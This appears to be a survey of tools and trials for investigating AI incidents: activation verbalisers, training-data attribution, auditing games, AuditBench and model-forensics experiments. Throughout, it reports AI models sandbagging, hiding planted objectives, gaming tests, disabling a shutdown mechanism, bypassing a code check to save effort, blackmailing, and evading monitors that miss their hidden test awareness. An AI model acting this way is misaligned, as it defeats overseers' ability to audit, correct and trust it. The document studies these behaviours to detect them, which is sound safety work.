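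Such a push might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. A further experiment reduces this concern. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and pushed the activations to match. Odd numbers became much more common, and a random push had less effect. The edit did not specify an odd or even number to write, so the text seems to have captured something about the reward itself. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

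The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response if the NLA's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, but this was only two sessions out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a result just above 5% may be noise. The changes between conditions are more convincing, because the rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test.

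NLAs also miss things. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected such a suspicion. The NLA's text did not mention the suspicion even for words next to where the model wrote it. An NLA's failure to mention a thought is therefore weak evidence that the model did not have it. In the arithmetic case, the NLA's text referred to deception only at the wrongly reported answer, and the researchers inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They may be right, but the lack of earlier references adds little support.

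Results for retrained models are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models from three families. They could reuse a model's natural language autoencoder (NLA) after the model had been lightly retrained, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also used NLAs to recover what the retraining had been for, with largely positive results. A developer could use this method to compare a model before and after a faulty update. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a study in which further training improved reconstruction while the NLA's success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

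Computation also limits how much of a transcript a reviewer can examine with an NLA. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents in the 2026 incidents produced transcripts of up to millions of tokens, so investigators have to choose which positions to examine.

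The researchers use NLA text as a source of hypotheses. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the other language appeared in an answer, the NLA's text suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data. That finding makes the explanation credible, regardless of where the original hint came from.

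### Influence functions

The search worked because someone had guessed what kind of faulty data to look for. Training-data attribution is meant to find the responsible examples without such a guess.

Ideally, an investigator would remove one training example, retrain the model and see what changed. Nobody can afford to do this for every example, so researchers estimate the result. An influence function, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to classical statistics, measures how a model's output would change if one example counted very slightly more in training:

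influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the slope of the model's error on example z with respect to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the average training error curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. ∇f converts a change in the parameters into a change in the output. Removing z from a training set of n examples should change the output by about −influence(z)/n.

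For example, suppose the "model" is just the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by 0.9, close to the true drop of 1, from 5 to 4.

The estimate is good because the error in this case has a simple shape with one lowest point. A large network's error has a far more complicated shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian is also too large to work with directly, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with eight billion parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the usual workarounds. Researchers use a simplified Hessian, compress the slopes into much shorter lists of numbers, or add up an example's effects at several points during training. Some avoid the formula and retrain models on random parts of the data, which takes more computation.

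Retraining can also test the estimates. To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and check whether the totals predict the models' outputs. Another common test is whether a method ranks documents that state a fact above those that don't. This test takes less compute but is less direct, because the model may not have learned the fact from the document that states it most clearly.

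*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a direct test of attribution methods. Researchers taught models false facts by corrupting training examples, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. For each altered name, they then removed the ten examples a method ranked highest and retrained the model. Models repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when baseline methods had. But the researchers had planted the cause in a limited set of examples, so removing ten could make a difference. A tendency such as Mythos 5's recklessness may instead come from small contributions by a vast number of training episodes.

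Other results are weaker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted a language model's training data. It also describes an attempt to change models' behaviour by altering influential training examples. This worked reliably only in vision models, and in language models the effects faded with longer training.

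*Under the Influence* (2026) raises the possibility that a training document may score highly because it shares a feature with the query that often accompanies the property of interest, rather than the property itself. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the top-scoring documents might share the question's format but contain no bad advice. Earlier evaluations on pretraining data had not explicitly checked for this.

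Duplicates are as much of a problem here as for input attribution. If a model learns the same falsehood from 500 web pages, even a perfect method gives each page a score near zero. A reviewer should group similar examples before scoring them and treat a high-scoring group as a candidate for a retraining experiment.

### Structure in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, argues that methods for explaining AI models produce illusions like the one in a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many points that some matched by chance.

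One demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found that many components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simple probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance, even though the network retained nothing from its training.

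A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, and the researchers had left it out on purpose. The probe, however, found real information, because even a random network gives different activations for reviews containing different words, such as "awful" and "wonderful". A defender of probing could fairly object that this is not a false positive, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. Méloux and colleagues draw the same distinction, and count the mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim as one of four separate ways an explanation can fail.

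SAEs have the same weakness. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features when they applied SAEs to random language models. A sensible-looking list of features is therefore little evidence that a model learned those concepts, because the structure may come from the text.

Méloux and colleagues propose running every analysis on a control network as well. The simplest control has the same design as the trained network but random weights. Other controls randomise a single block of the network, which helps show where a feature arose, or use a version from partway through training, which helps show when. When probes were compared with those on a random network, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. Méloux and colleagues call this comparison a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass it.

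Steering experiments with NLAs have an advantage over merely reading the text, since a random network has no behaviour to change. But interventions still need a control, because causal methods also produced explanations for random networks in a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues, which the paper cites. In Anthropic's odd-number experiment, the random push was that control. NLAs have no obvious random-network version, because a verbaliser that starts as a copy of a random model could not write sentences. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the NLA trained on implausible statements.

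### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring the results.

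One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team has also done considerable work investigating incidents, including the break-ins during Anthropic's tests and the one at AISI.

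Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but easier to translate its activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. A monitor can still be useful if the text contains an invented name but gets the general theme right, because a person or another system can check the transcript it flags. It is a more serious problem if the text omits the theme altogether, as happened in the blackmail scenario, where the text did not mention the suspicion that the model had put in writing. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

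## Trials of whether explanations help investigators find a fault

Most experiments on explanation methods score the explanations without anyone trying to use them. In a smaller group of trials, researchers plant a fault in a model, give the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. These trials matter to incident reviews because even a faithful explanation is of little use if the investigator overlooks or misreads it.

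### Faulty image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers with known faults. In one case, every training picture of a bird had sky behind it and every picture of a dog had a bamboo forest, so the network could rely on the background. Heat maps revealed this spurious cue, but they did not reliably reveal another fault, wrong labels in the training data. This may be because a network trained to mislabel dogs can still rely on the part of the picture that shows the dog.

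The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw a model's predictions along with heat maps and judged whether the model was ready for sale. They relied mostly on whether the predictions were right, and failed to identify defective models from the heat maps. They could therefore have approved a model that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons, even though heat maps are supposed to expose this kind of fault.

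In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues made the task more realistic by studying cases where the user did not know which spurious cue to look for. They tested feature-attribution heat maps, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. All three were ineffective, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background, which a heat map cannot pick out as an object. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue that the model did not use.

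Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one. An investigator who suspects that a network reads the hospital's tag on an X-ray can check whether the explanation highlights the tag, then cover it and run the network again. Without that suspicion, the investigator has to notice the tag among everything else in the picture. Even confirming a suspicion requires running the network with the tag covered, because the highlighting can be a false alarm.

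Casper and colleagues took an intermediate step towards testing discovery in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden rule that makes the network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. The 16 attribution tools they tried often failed to identify the triggers, even on pictures that contained them. They also tested seven tools that use the network to generate new images. These tools can in principle reveal a trigger that appears in none of the investigator's pictures, which no heat map can do. A post-incident reviewer has an easier task in this respect, because the transcript usually contains whatever set off the failure.

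### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the first prominent trial of this kind on a language model, which Anthropic ran. The researchers taught a model about errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this training searched the model for anything concerning and tried to find the cause.

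Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights and its training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it can't show how much the weights contributed, because there were only four teams and each had either both the weights and the data or neither. The training data included documents that described the reward-model errors, so a team that searched it well could read about the fault directly.

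People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%.

Investigators did worse in a similar game at AISI. One team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and another tried to identify them. The second team tested ten methods, including prompting, probes on the models' activations and further training, and none was reliable.

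### AuditBench

One hidden objective is too few to compare tools properly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter the user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others write code that passes only the specific tests it will face. The researchers taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained it not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

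The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
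| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format, and may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. Having the model write the user's message works in a similar way. Some models had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. In the user's role, these models often wrote as someone who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this.

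Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of models, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 runs without an SAE, eight with an SAE, and 15 using text completion with a helper.

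### When a good clue does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce accurate clues and still not improve the agent's success, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. This is partly because agents don't use their tools enough; in two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool, they never called it. The helper largely fixed this by trying many prompts automatically.

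Tools can also distract the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those. With Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and it often tested ideas from the summaries. It then missed behaviours it would normally have found.

The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed features about the format of programming-contest problems. This was a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An experimenter who already knows the fault would probably count those features as a success for the SAE. Scores for a tool on its own can therefore measure how well it confirms a known fault, when an investigator needs help finding an unknown one.

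Some of the gap may be due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model from 2025. A stronger investigator might make better use of an SAE. A person might too, though the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' study also paid little attention to their heat maps.

### Training a model to report on itself

An alternative is to train the model to describe its own behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made all of them describe what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models that had learned their behaviours in other ways. With it, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviours correctly at least some of the time.

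The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs when given this method as a tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the lead may be very small.

The add-on often reports behaviours that a model does not have. On models with no planted behaviour, it tends to report behaviours from its own training examples. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from AISI's sandbagging models, compared with a false-alarm rate of 15.8% on AuditBench models. If those rates are comparable, one such report roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. That helps an investigator choose what to test next, but is far from enough to conclude that the model is sandbagging.

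The researchers also applied the add-on to a copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The add-on reported 16 of the model's 52 planted habits but not the aim behind them, which was to score well with reward models. A review that relied only on these reports would have missed the root cause.

Automated auditors are similarly weak at catching careful sabotage. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter that summarises research, reports a study in which pre-release audits caught models that sabotaged work openly. But agents working alone missed subtler sabotage, and people had to read the transcripts to catch it. METR had to correct AI analysts in its live inquiry at OpenAI for much the same reason.

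### Misalignment or mistake

In all these trials, the investigator looks for an unknown tendency. After a real incident, the harmful action is already known, and the investigator has to explain it. Some researchers call this work "model forensics". They want to establish whether the model knowingly acted against its user's intentions, which they class as misalignment, or caused harm without realising it, which they class as a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why the distinction matters in practice. If a model deletes code that monitors it because it is confused, a simple filter that asks for approval before deletions should be enough. A model that deleted the code on purpose would look for a way around the filter.

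The post lists ten cases where alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to deceive a user by inventing search results. The real results contained fake content defaming Anthropic, which the model had taken for an attack hidden in its input. In another, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, apparently to preserve themselves. They stopped disabling it when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

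Some of the ten cases are less reassuring than others. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often cheated on a task by copying in the test answers. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of cheating. The post attributes the cheating to poor judgement, but a model that cheated knowingly might also stop when made to report on itself. The post also attributes overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview to the model being too eager to finish the user's task. Anthropic later blamed a similar tendency, which it called recklessness, for part of the real break-ins, so a model can do harm without plotting against its developer.

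The research paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination*, uses a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, without assuming that it is faithful. They then edit the prompt or the environment to test each explanation's predictions. The paper applies this protocol to six settings in which models misbehave without having been trained to do so for the experiment.

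In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work. The library is full of old errors, so the new check blocks the save. In 13% of runs, the model uses a workaround instead of fixing the errors, which breaks its instructions. Its reasoning often mentions that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The model used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. But a model that was unable to fix so many errors would do the same. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors should stay when asked about the same situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding effort.

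The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object to its workaround. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it knew, it would choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after honest work. But it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it, so the researchers report only that they found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

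*Why did my model do that?*, an earlier set of cases, shows how several reasons can combine. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and discovered in the company's files that the company's main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned the investors or otherwise raised the alarm in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material reduced this to 35%, and removing several other concerns as well reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had also removed other reasons. An investigator who changed one thing at a time would have wrongly ruled out the country as a reason, as with the mail filter's two warning signs.

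The recipient also affected how often Kimi raised the alarm, which it did in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board but only 23% when writing to a regulator. If ethics alone had driven its behavior, Kimi should have reported to the regulator at least as often. When asked for its reasons, Kimi endorsed many at once, and the reason it gave most often was not the one with the largest effect.

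These experiments are more careful than reading a transcript for signs of wrongdoing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that reward hacking is deliberate because models acknowledge a rule before breaking it, and because a model that cheats once almost always cheats again. The first observation is good evidence. The second is weaker, because repetition makes an accident unlikely but a model that misunderstood the rules would also repeat its mistake.

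Mythos 5 is hard to place in either category. It sometimes wrote that its target might be real, then argued against this and carried on. The forensics researchers acknowledge that a model may not have a single coherent belief or motive, and they define a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Investigators can use that definition to establish that Mythos 5 was reckless without first determining what it knew.

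### From one action to a tendency

A motive defined in this way should also help predict what a model will do next. Researchers at AISI use "propensity" for what a model will try to do, as opposed to its capability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that alignment evaluations have to determine whether a model will misbehave, while ordinary evaluations test what it can do.

One of AISI's researchers distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that current training reliably prevents flagrant misbehaviour. The second is that it doesn't, for whatever reason. The third is that it fails for reasons theorists have long predicted, for example because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. An experiment in which a model blackmails someone refutes the first claim, but it doesn't help decide between the other two, because the model might have been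 playing a role.

The AISI team models how a system makes decisions and uses statistics to infer the factors behind its behaviour. One researcher wants the field to judge such models by how well they predict behaviour in settings that weren't used to build them. This would be a demanding check on a post-incident review. Claude Opus 5 always held back in one replayed incident and almost never did so in another, so an explanation based only on the first would have predicted the second badly.

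The method is at an early stage. The test settings took so much work to build that the samples were small, and the team realised partway through that it should have asked some different questions.

### How realistic planted faults are

Experimenters who plant a fault know what investigators should find, but the fault may be too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow topic, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference alone often revealed the topic. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only send prompts, and over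 30 times better at identifying details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overlearned a theme present in every training example. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the behaviour too. Real faults usually arise in training on a vast range of tasks, so their traces would probably be much fainter.

AuditBench has the same problem. Another team had the AuditBench models continue random three-token strings, then picked out the continuations that a different model gave the lowest probability. With these, the agent's average success rate rose to 73%, higher than with any tool in the original study. But the models' secrets were poorly hidden if random text could bring them out. The method did not expose the sandbagging in AISI's models.

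Shenoy and colleagues' add-on described a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the model had acquired the behaviour after the add-on was trained, but in 8% to 10% when the behaviour had been there from the start. This is a further reason for caution, because developers investigating their own models will often face the second case. They may have no clean version to start from.

Natural faults avoid these problems, but nobody knows their true causes for certain, so the forensics researchers have to rely on several independent experiments agreeing. They also tried a compromise, in which two models do the same harmful thing for different reasons. One model follows a secret instruction to send money to an address that differs by a single letter from a friend's. The other pays the friend honestly, but the researchers then alter its record to show the false address throughout, so a good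 investigation should incriminate only the first model.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a harmful tendency that arose on its own while the open model OLMo 2 was learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers rank the training pairs by how strongly they suspect each one of contributing to the tendency. They then remove the top 30,000, or swap which answer counts as better, and retrain the model. If the retrained model gives fewer harmful answers, that is evidence about what caused a real fault. This test is possible because OLMo's developers released the training data and intermediate versions of the model, while the companies in the 2026 incidents did not release theirs.

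### The tools that reviews use

In both the trials and the reviews of real incidents, tools that work through a model's behaviour have so far been more useful than tools that read its activations. Anthropic gave most weight to written reasoning and follow-up questions, and its strongest evidence against its July explanation came from edited replays. The forensics studies independently reached a similar view, and found that editing the prompt or surroundings was by far the best way to check an explanation. However, they did not read activations, so they did not compare the two kinds of tool.

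AuditBench is less informative about incident reviews than its ranking may suggest. Its models do not write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had trained them not to confess, so it could not fairly test the two methods that Anthropic trusts most. It also did not test replaying edited transcripts or searching training data. None of the 2026 reviews used its best tool, text completion, as a main method, though that tool might still help a reviewer who wants to know what a model learned in training.

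The trials differ most from real investigations in access to training data. All three successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game had this data, and the team without it failed. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own training data, but METR's investigators at OpenAI had no access to it.
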